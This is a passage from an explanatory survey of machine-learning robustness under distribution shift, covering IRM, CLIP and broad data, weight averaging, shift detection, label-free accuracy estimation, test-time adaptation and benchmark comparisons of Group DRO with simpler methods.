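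For nonlinear features, no fixed number of domains is enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs near the training domains and all the features everywhere else. With 100 environmental features and one choice of cutoff for "near", it differs from the intended predictor on fewer than four in a million training inputs, so the difference barely affects the IRMv1 penalty. In a domain far enough from the training domains, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input. If the correlations there are reversed strongly enough, it can be wrong about 97% of the time. Training domains that covered the whole range of possible environments would rule this predictor out, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training would then do well too.

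Defenders of IRM have some answers. Arjovsky and colleagues said that the number of domains required by their linear theorem was pessimistic, and that they could not prove a nonlinear version. In their experiments, two or three domains were often enough, perhaps because in many problems no misleading feature happens to look stable. The nonlinear result also shows only that a bad predictor exists and scores well, not that gradient descent would find one with such an odd boundary. This is a fair point, but it means that any success would be due to the training process rather than the objective, and the theory of IRM covers little of that process.

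Another reply is that IRM suits only some shifts. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) builds variants of the coloured digits to separate the cases. In some, colour depends on the label or on the noise in the label, so the relation between image and label changes with the domain. In another, $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed, so a flexible model with enough data can learn the stable relation by ordinary training, and an invariance penalty adds little.

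IRMv1 is also a weaker check than the original constraint because it tests only a single multiplier $w$. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a model that always outputs zero passes this check, though its high loss normally rules it out. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reverses the digits task, making colour the stable feature and shape the misleading one. IRMv1's failures are clearest in that version.

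*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general diagnosis. Invariant prediction is guaranteed to work when the training domains cover every combination of stable and misleading features, which nobody can check with only a few domains. Without that guarantee, the penalty is a form of regularisation that may raise the chance of success. It can also do harm if it discards information about the stable features or makes the model worse on the training domains, because a model that works everywhere must work on those too. Vuong and colleagues propose a method designed to keep the information about stable features, and they cite several comparisons in which earlier methods did not consistently beat ordinary training.

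What each method needs to be told often settles which of them a developer can use at all.

| Method | What the developer must supply | Shift it prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled inputs from the place of use | A known change in inputs that the training data cover |
| CVaR | The size of the shift, as the smallest share of the data to protect | New proportions of any groups at least that large, recorded or not |
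| DRO with transport distance | The size of the shift, and a way to measure distance between examples | Limited changes to the examples themselves |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | New proportions of the named groups |
| IRM | A domain label for every training example, from enough different domains | New domains in which the stable features predict as before |

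## The case for broader data and ordinary training

Some researchers would broaden the training data rather than change the training objective, as group DRO and IRM do. They attribute failures under distribution shift to gaps in the training set. In their view, a network fails to recognise a cow on a beach because it was trained on too few such photographs, and collecting more of them would help more than a more sophisticated loss. Critics of IRM partly support this view, since they accept that ordinary training would work well if the training domains covered every environment in which the model might be used.

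Suppose that, at the hospital whose portable machines print a small "P" on each image, 80% of the marked images show pneumonia. At a second hospital, which uses portables for routine checks, only 20% of the marked images do. If a developer pools equal numbers of marked images from the two, half of them show pneumonia. If half of the unmarked images do too, the letter by itself doesn't predict pneumonia, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network that relies on it. The developer doesn't have to know that the letter is a problem or label any groups. But a network that can tell the hospitals apart could still use the letter, so two hospitals may not be enough.

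### A survey of 204 models

The first evidence comes from the study that introduced the measure of effective robustness, in which Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Of these, 78 were standard networks trained on the usual 1.2 million photographs. In 86 others, the training or design included a technique meant to make the model robust, such as unusual data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or training against adversarial changes. Another 30 were trained on far more data.

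The survey separates synthetic shifts, which add noise or blur to existing images, from natural shifts, which use unmodified images from another source. Natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set collected by repeating the original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects against random backgrounds and from random angles.

On ImageNetV2, the trend line through the standard models fits almost perfectly, so a more robust model would stand out above it, but few did. Most robustness interventions helped little or not at all on natural shifts, even when they worked well on synthetic ones. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

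Training on more data sometimes improved effective robustness, but only slightly. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5, but one trained on 300 million images from Google scored −0.2. More of the same data did not improve it. When Taori and colleagues trained on random subsets of ImageNet, down to a thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the same trend line.

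Taori and colleagues expected to need new algorithms as well as more data, since even a thousand times more data left most of the accuracy gap open. Their survey included no models trained with DRO or IRM, so it is not evidence against either method. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, some robustness measures did help. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinarily trained counterpart. The highest effective robustness from extra data was 29.1 points.

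### CLIP

Much larger gains came the next year with CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP learned from 400 million images and their captions. It has two networks, one that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$ and another that turns a text $s$ into a list $h(s)$ of the same length. Training uses a contrastive objective, which raises the similarity $g(x)\cdot h(s)$ for images and their own captions relative to mismatched pairs.

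To classify an image, one writes a caption for each class $c$ and picks the closest:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \ g(x)\cdot h(\text{“a photo of a } c\text{”})$$

CLIP can therefore do a task such as ImageNet without training on any of its labelled examples, which is known as zero-shot classification.

The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on seven natural shifts as on the ImageNet test. The CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues suggest this is partly because a model that has not trained on ImageNet cannot learn coincidental patterns found only in that dataset. It can still learn any that ImageNet shares with the web.

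### Was it the data, the captions or the objective?

CLIP departed from earlier practice in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) lists five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions used in training, the captions used at test time, and the contrastive objective. The subset experiments had already made size an unlikely cause, so the paper tests the other four.

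To test the effect of training captions, Fang et al. (2022) collected the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained CLIP on the images with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Both models fell on roughly the same trend line, well below the original CLIP. Starting from the original CLIP's text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

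In the reverse test, Fang and colleagues kept the diverse images and dropped most of the language. They took a network trained on 15 million Flickr images without any text and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of those images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection with full captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

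Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness advantage. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone gave little or no robustness, and over a hundred variations of the test captions raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy. Captions help indirectly, by letting people train on varied web images without labelling them.

These experiments are careful, but the comparison on ImageNet photographs used weak models. The best CLIP model trained on the full Flickr text classified only 31.5% of ImageNet correctly, and captions might matter more at higher accuracy. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that captions do contribute. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, also found that CLIP consistently did better than ordinary classifiers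 when both learned from similar mixtures of photographs, paintings, clip art and other styles. They think this may be because captions carry richer information. Still, both kinds of model became more robust as the mixture widened, so the dispute is over how much captions add to the effect of the data.

### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Developers rarely use a general model without adapting it. A hospital, for example, would fine-tune it on its own X-rays, which can reduce the robustness the hospital wanted. When Radford and colleagues trained a new final layer for CLIP on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely imitates ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet.

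Radford and colleagues said they had no confident explanation. One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the new data. If a feature helps to recognise sculptures but not ImageNet photographs, training can overwrite it without raising that loss.

The damage is also hard to notice from accuracy on the original distribution. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP at two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, while accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who compared the two models on ImageNet alone could easily pick the one that performs worse under shift.

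Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the two models' parameters. If $\theta_0$ holds the original parameters and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the new model uses

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ as the default. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run. The table gives accuracy for the best CLIP model, fine-tuned in all its layers on ImageNet.

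| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Averaged parameters | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an older standard network got wrong. The averaged model outperforms both the original and the fine-tuned model on every test, but it recovers only part of the original's consistency. The gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy under shift was 3.2 points for the original model, 17.6 after fine-tuning and 9.9 after averaging.

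The fine-tuned network started from the original, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. This is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting points gives a network that does no better than guessing.

The gain is easiest to explain when only the final layer changes, because averaging parameters is then the same as averaging the models' scores. Each model tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. For a sketch of a lemon, the original might score "lemon" 5 and "tennis ball" 1, while the fine-tuned model scores them 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball", so the combined model predicts "lemon", as the more confident original did. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the fine-tuned model is usually the more confident one.

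*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same averaging to language models fine-tuned on reasoning problems. Longer fine-tuning makes these models more accurate but their answers less varied, and the averaging is meant to keep both the accuracy and the variety.

### Measurements on newer models

These experiments are several years old, and the trend since then has favoured broad data. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model from Meta trained on 5.4 billion images with captions, then on 22 million videos. Without fine-tuning, it scores 85.4% on ImageNet and averages 86.8% on the five shifts in the table, 13 points above the original CLIP. Two of the five tests use only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which makes them easier, so the higher average does not show that the shifts no longer reduce accuracy.

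Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) also point out in *LAION-C* that web collections already contain many images like those in the older tests. Supporters of broad data can reply that it is meant to cover such images, but that leaves open how the models would perform on a shift that the web does not cover.

*DINOv3* (2025) describes an image network trained without captions or labels. With a simple classifier trained on ImageNet added, the network does about as well as the best caption-trained models on sketches and ImageNet-R, and comes close behind Perception Encoder on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The models were trained on different images, so the comparison is not controlled, but the result fits the claim that robustness does not depend on language.

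*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to the ImageNet survey for language models. It plots loss on general text against loss on test tasks, such as commonsense questions, for over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Checkpoints from the same training set fall along a smooth curve. Changing the training set moved the curve substantially, but changing the model's size, the optimiser settings or even the architecture, from a transformer to the very different Mamba, barely moved it.

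So two models trained on the same text to the same loss should do about equally well on the test tasks. However, the models trained for the study had only about 420 million parameters, and the study did not vary the kind of objective or later stages such as fine-tuning.

The clearest recent evidence against this view comes from robotics. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) compares two ways of training models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers trained one model with a new objective and another to imitate demonstrations in the ordinary way, both on the same augmented data. The two did almost equally well under the original conditions, succeeding 81.6% and 82.0% of the time respectively. When the camera, lighting or background changed, or the sensors became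 noisy, the model trained with the new objective succeeded 69.1% of the time and the ordinary one 38.2%.

The result comes from one benchmark and was reported by the method's designers, so it is not conclusive, and augmented copies are a poor substitute for data from new places. But it shows that the training objective can make a large difference when the data are fixed, as they are for most developers. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) adds that researchers have done little to test the robustness of vision-language models outside image classification, so results on ImageNet may not carry over to other tasks.

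### Data from the right places

Broader training data helps only if it covers the shift a model will face. Wortsman and colleagues tested CLIP on two specialised collections, satellite images and wildlife-camera photographs, and its zero-shot accuracy was below 30% on both. Averaging still improved on the fine-tuned models, by 3.5 and 6.2 points. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models with strong scores on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images and charts. A hospital can't assume that a model trained on billions of web images will work well on images from its portable X-ray machines.

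Kempf and colleagues measured how well training data from other domains can replace data from the test domain. A CLIP model trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5% of test sketches. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Including sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%, so the other styles closed less than half of the gap. The other styles hardly helped with quick doodles. Even a model that had trained on doodles of some classes recognised only 1.7% of doodles of the other classes.

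Adding images in a new style for only some classes can lower accuracy on the others. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some of the test classes to the diverse mixture, accuracy on sketches of the remaining classes fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. Adding sketches of unrelated classes instead raised it to 36.9%. The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it had trained on as sketches. A hospital could make the same mistake by training on a partner's pneumonia images but not its healthy ones, since the model could then learn to treat traits of the partner's scanner as signs of disease.

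Simply adding more data fills gaps slowly. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared training on 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs, using the same amount of computing. The extra data made no significant difference on established, mostly Western tests, but it helped more with material that is rare on the web. For example, accuracy at identifying where in the world a household photograph came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Giving seven rare languages a larger share of the training mixture also improved results on low-resource languages and cultural diversity, with little loss elsewhere. Changing the mixture in this way is a form of reweighting, so changing the data and changing the objective are less distinct than people in the debate suggest.

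More data cannot resolve a disagreement about labels either. If two hospitals define pneumonia differently, pooling their images gives the model conflicting labels for similar cases.

Cleaning a large dataset can also make it less diverse. Wang and colleagues found that a standard quality filter, which keeps image-text pairs that CLIP scores as well matched, reduced the data's cultural diversity. They therefore removed only harmful images and personal information from their main dataset. Nobody can check 100 billion pairs by hand, and anyone who can publish a captioned image may be able to plant a poisoned example among them.

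## The case for checking and adapting the model in use

Even broad training data cannot include images from a scanner that nobody has built yet, and no list of groups or domains can include that scanner. Some researchers therefore want developers to monitor models in use and correct them there. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, complain that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently when their inputs change, whereas well-designed software gives a warning. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go further and adjust the model during use. Their method needs neither labels nor the original training data, which suits a hospital that bought its model from somebody else.

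### Detecting a shift

Comparing raw pixels works poorly because an X-ray has so many of them. Rabanser and colleagues first reduce each image to a few numbers. Of the reductions they tried, the best overall was the list of class probabilities that the model already outputs. For each class, they compare the probabilities on held-out images from the source with those on new images, using the largest gap between the two cumulative curves (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test):

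$$Z = \sup_z \left| F_{\text{source}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z) \right|$$

Here $F(z)$ is the share of images whose probability is at most $z$. Suppose 70% of images at the first hospital get a pneumonia probability of at most 0.5, compared with 55% at the second, and this gap of 0.15 is the largest at any $z$. With 1,000 images from each hospital, chance alone produces a largest gap above 0.06 only 5% of the time, so the test detects the difference. With 100 images from each, that threshold rises to 0.19, and the test misses the same gap.

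The researchers simulated shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10, from faint noise to missing classes. The test detected 19% of them with 10 new images, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. With 100 images it caught 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones.

More images also make the test more sensitive to harmless differences. COIL-100, one of the collections in the study, shows 100 objects from all sides. The researchers trained a classifier on views from one half of the circle and evaluated it on the other half. The test detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The test even detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which was also harmless.

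To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell new images from old ones. An expert then labels the images that this classifier most confidently classifies as new, and the developer checks the original model's answers against those labels. They report that this takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there are images. A hospital could also have a radiologist label 100 new X-rays chosen at random. If the model is right on 80, its accuracy is probably between 72% and 88%. This estimate is imprecise but requires no assumption about the shift.

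### Estimating accuracy without labels

Where even 100 labels are too expensive, a developer can try to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. The simplest estimate, the average confidence, is often too high on unfamiliar data because networks are overconfident there. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy from the number of images whose confidence exceeds a threshold.

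Suppose the model is right on 800 of 1,000 labelled X-rays that the first hospital kept out of training. The hospital looks for the confidence level that exactly 800 of them exceed, say 0.72. If 690 of 1,000 unlabelled X-rays at the second hospital exceed 0.72, the estimated accuracy there is 69%. In general, for $m$ new images, a confidence score $s$ and a threshold $t$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[s(x_j) > t]$$

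Some of the 800 confident answers at the first hospital are wrong, and some of the other 200 are right. The threshold is chosen to make these two numbers equal, and the estimate for the second hospital is correct if they are equal there too. If 150 of the second hospital's 690 confident answers are wrong and only 60 of the other 310 are right, the true accuracy is 60%, not the estimated 69%.

On natural shifts of ImageNet, the estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence, after the researchers calibrated the model's confidence for both methods. The estimates were much worse when test images showed kinds of animal missing from the training data, even though the classes were the same. On one such test, the average error was 11.4 points, compared with 4.2 when the kinds of animal were in the training data.

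*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods give a score instead of an accuracy, so the benchmark measures how well they rank the models by accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means that the predicted order is exactly right, and −1 that it is exactly reversed. The table shows the four methods that did best overall. Agreement measures how often different models give the same answer, and neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model's answer stays the same when the image is slightly altered. COTT compares the predicted labels with the label frequencies in the source data.

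| Test data | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT | Methods above 0.7, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (noise, blur and similar corruptions) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures) | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 4 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in new places) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from another hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 | 2 |
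| Waterbirds (waterbirds on land) | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 | 1 |

Earlier papers mostly tested their methods on synthetic corruptions. Many of the methods do well there, but only four of the ten exceed 0.7 on corrupted ImageNet images. On the chest X-rays, three of those four tend to give the best score to one of the worst models, so a hospital that relied on any of the three to choose a model would tend to choose badly.

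The last two rows are unusually hard tests because every image in them has the same true label, while COTT assumes that class frequencies change little. But Yu and colleagues suspect a more general cause, that models are confidently wrong about groups in which a misleading feature points to the wrong answer. For example, if a printed "P" makes a model confident that a healthy patient has pneumonia, the number of confident answers doesn't fall, and neither does the ATC estimate. When the researchers split another dataset by object class, which produces subgroups without such a feature, the correlations stayed high.

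### Why every method needs an assumption

The first hospital treats only adults, and every X-ray there with a shadow in the upper chest shows disease. Two labelling rules fit its data perfectly. Under one, the shadow always means disease, while under the other it means disease in adults but is normal in infants, whose thymus gland can cast such a shadow. The second hospital treats infants, and 20 of its 100 X-rays show an infant with the shadow. A model that labels every shadow as disease is right on all 100 images if the first rule is true and on 80 if the second is. The training data, the new images and the model's outputs are identical in both cases, so any method must give the same estimate of the model's accuracy for both, and that estimate will be off by at least 10 percentage points in one of them.

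The problem remains even when the new hospital has no unfamiliar kinds of image. In the earlier example, a shadow appears on 70% of pneumonia images and 30% of healthy ones. At the first hospital, 30% of patients have pneumonia, so 42% of images have the shadow. At the second, 62% do. If pneumonia has become more common but looks the same, a model that calls every shadow pneumonia is still 70% accurate. If the mix of images has changed but the probability of disease given the image has not, the same model is 63% accurate.

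Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the model, we can determine its accuracy on the new data only if we know enough about the shift to determine $P(y \mid x)$ there. That knowledge would also let us work out the best possible predictor, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the new task.

### Adapting to each batch

Test-time adaptation changes the model as unlabelled inputs arrive. Its simplest form uses batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that puts each internal feature on a standard scale:

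$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$, and the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ normally come from the training data. Suppose a feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 at the first hospital, and a brighter scanner adds 3 to it. The feature's average on the new images is then $(8-5)/2 = 1.5$ after normalisation, but the later layers expect 0. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on a batch of new images removes the difference. On the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, this alone cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%.

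Tent recomputes the statistics in the same way and then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, to lower the entropy of the predictions:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For two classes, probabilities of 70% and 30% give 0.61, while 90% and 10% give 0.33. Wang and colleagues chose it because confident predictions are more often right, so making predictions more confident should on the whole make them more accurate. Minimising entropy for a single image has the useless solution of giving all the probability to whichever class is already ahead. Tent therefore averages the entropy over a batch, whose images all share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$. It makes its predictions for each batch before adjusting these parameters, so the adjustment takes effect from the next batch.

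Tent reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C further, to 14.3%. On ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to ImageNet, its error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone and 50.2% for a network trained with adversarial noise. But confidence is unreliable when most of the model's predictions are wrong. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%.

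### When adaptation makes the model worse

Recomputed statistics are reliable only if the batch is large and varied. With $n$ images, the estimated mean is typically off by $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is an eighth of a standard deviation for 64 images and half of one for four. (The error is smaller in layers that also average over positions in the image.)

A change in class balance does damage even in large batches. Suppose a feature averages +2 on pneumonia images and −2 on healthy ones. In an evenly mixed batch its mean is 0, and normalisation preserves the difference. If every patient in a batch has pneumonia, the mean is +2, and subtracting it moves the images' average to 0, halfway between sick and healthy, so the network loses the evidence it needed.

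Early studies of adaptation used inconsistent settings, which made the methods hard to assess. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) therefore tested ten methods on the same benchmark and found that none could handle every common type of shift.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show how large the damage can be in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*. They combined recomputed statistics with averaging over each image and its mirror image, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 57.5% to 79.7%. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method worked well when the styles arrived mixed or one after another. But when the images arrived sorted by class, its accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model.

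Their remedy is to label a few images as they arrive and use the labels to choose between the adapted and unadapted predictions for each batch. On the sorted images this reached 51.3%, barely better than never adapting. On CIFAR-10-C it reached 79.3%, keeping nearly all of the gain from adapting, with about 600 labels across 15 kinds of corruption. The labels therefore mainly protect against harm, and a hospital that can obtain them gets most of the benefit of adaptation with much less risk.

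Developers have also tried to make adaptation without labels safer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which learns only from inputs whose predictions already have low entropy, and SAR, which looks for parameters that can change slightly without changing the entropy much. These methods still have settings, such as the learning rate, that must be chosen without labelled examples from the new distribution. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) compares ways of doing this. Choosing settings without labels worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only consistently good approaches used a few test labels or the original training data. The one adaptation method that was not sensitive to its settings resets the model to its original state at every step, which prevents both errors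 and improvements from accumulating.

Test-time adaptation can also give unstable results across hospitals when models outline structures in medical scans. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) attributes this instability to the signals, such as entropy, that developers use in place of labels.

More elaborate adaptation methods are not reliably better than simple ones. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that very simple methods can match them after careful tuning. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* tested methods on images arriving at a constant speed, so that slow methods fell behind, and found that a method from 2020 beat SAR, a method from 2023.

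### Attacks through the inputs

Adaptation also gives attackers a new way to change a model's predictions. Once a model adapts to a batch of X-rays, its prediction for one patient depends on the other patients' images, because the whole batch shares the same statistics and parameters. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) shows that someone who manipulates a small number of test inputs can change the predictions for the others. Careful checks of the training data don't prevent this, and a certificate for the original model doesn't cover the adapted one.

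Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in a batch of 64 images, and an attacker replaces four of them with images on which it equals 16. The mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4, so normalisation shrinks the differences among the other 60 images to about a quarter. The median would hardly change. The paper explores two defences: using robust estimates of the statistics, and starting from a model trained to resist adversarial changes to its inputs.

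Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, reply that earlier work may have overstated the danger by assuming that attackers can read the model's current parameters and see other users' inputs. An attacker with this access can design very damaging images, but few real attackers could do either. When they tested existing attacks under more realistic conditions, adaptation methods were more robust than researchers had believed. The paper also presents a stronger attack that works without access to other users' inputs, so keeping those inputs secret is not a sufficient defence on its own. Resetting the model after each batch would stop an attack from affecting later patients, but not those in the same batch.

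## Do specialised training methods beat ordinary training when both are tuned equally?

Group DRO trains a model to do well on the group where it performs worst, and IRM looks for features that predict the label equally well in every domain. People who favour these methods expect a more robust model from the same data, while people who favour broad data expect little from a new training objective. One could train one model with a specialised method and another with ordinary training, then compare them in a new domain, but every method has settings, such as the weight of IRM's penalty, that someone has to choose by looking at some data.

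### Choosing settings for a domain nobody has seen

Suppose a developer has X-rays from hospitals A, B and C and wants a model for hospital D. If she tunes the penalty for accuracy at D, D is no longer unseen, but tuning it for accuracy at A, B and C may favour features that fail at D. In the coloured-digit task, colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training domains, so a developer who tunes on those domains will set the penalty to zero.

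Choosing settings by their accuracy on the test domain also inflates results by chance. If that accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 equally good runs will score about 2.8 points above the average. A researcher who tries 20 settings of a new method and one setting of ordinary training can therefore report a gain even if the new method is no better.

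Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite called DomainBed to deal with this. It holds out one domain at a time, gives every method the same number of random settings to try, and offers three ways of picking among them:

- Training-domain validation sets aside some images from each training domain and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on them.
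- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one of the training domains, measures accuracy there, repeats this for each training domain, and picks the setting with the best average. The developer then retrains on all of them.
- Test-domain validation picks the setting that does best on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it as an upper limit, and restrict it to one look per setting, at the end of training.

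"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared 14 methods on seven image datasets. Under the same conditions, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training in this study also beat the average of all earlier published results, which suggests that many papers had compared a new method with a weak baseline.

The model-selection rule mattered more than the training method on their version of the coloured digits. With training-domain validation, ordinary training averaged 51.5% and IRM 52.0%. With test-domain validation, they averaged 57.8% and 67.7%. So IRM can produce a better model, but a developer without labels from the test domain cannot tell which setting produces it. A few labelled images from hospital D would make that possible, but the developer would then be solving a different problem, in which some test-domain labels are available.

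### Shifts that nobody designed

Several of DomainBed's datasets are artificial, like the coloured digits, or differ only in drawing style. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. Some include a validation domain distinct from both the training and test domains, so researchers can tune for new domains without using the test domain.

For tissue slides, the training data come from three hospitals, the validation data from a fourth and the test data from a fifth. Ordinary training reached 93.2% on held-out images from the first three hospitals and 70.3% at the fifth. At the fifth hospital, Group DRO reached 68.4%, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%. CORAL pushes the features of different domains towards the same mean and covariance. Repeated runs differed by 6 to 8 points, so the order of the top few methods is uncertain, but none of the three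 specialised methods recovered the 23 points that ordinary training lost at the fifth hospital.

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% with ordinary training to 70.0% when judging whether online comments were toxic. The groups were comments that mention particular identities, and all of them appeared in training. The method helped with known groups on which the model did badly, the problem it was designed for, but not with an unfamiliar hospital.

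### Simpler ways to use group labels

Even when Group DRO helps, the improvement may not come from its worst-case objective, because Group DRO also uses group labels, which ordinary training does not. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tests much simpler methods that use the same labels. One discards examples at random from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest, then trains in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images in each of the four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795.

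Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, change even less. They train a network on all the data in the ordinary way, then keep every layer but the last and fit a new last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. They reason that a network trained on Waterbirds has learned to recognise both birds and backgrounds, but gives the background too much weight in the final decision. If so, the developer needs to correct only the last layer's weights, not the features.

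The table gives worst-group accuracy, with each method's figures as its own authors reported them.

| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrities' hair colour | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, best settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Equal groups by discarding data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| New last layer, fitted on held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| New last layer, fitted on training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% |

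Both simple methods come close to Group DRO on the bird task. Discarding data does badly on the sentence task, where equal sampling also failed for Sagawa and colleagues. Last-layer retraining is the stronger of the two, but its better row is not quite a fair comparison, because it fits the last layer on held-out data that Group DRO uses only to choose settings. When Kirichenko and colleagues used training data instead, the method fell 8 points behind Group DRO on hair colour and 6 on sentences. So most of the improvement over ordinary training seems to come from knowing the groups, and the worst-case objective helps on some tasks.

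### A larger comparison, with sound and motion

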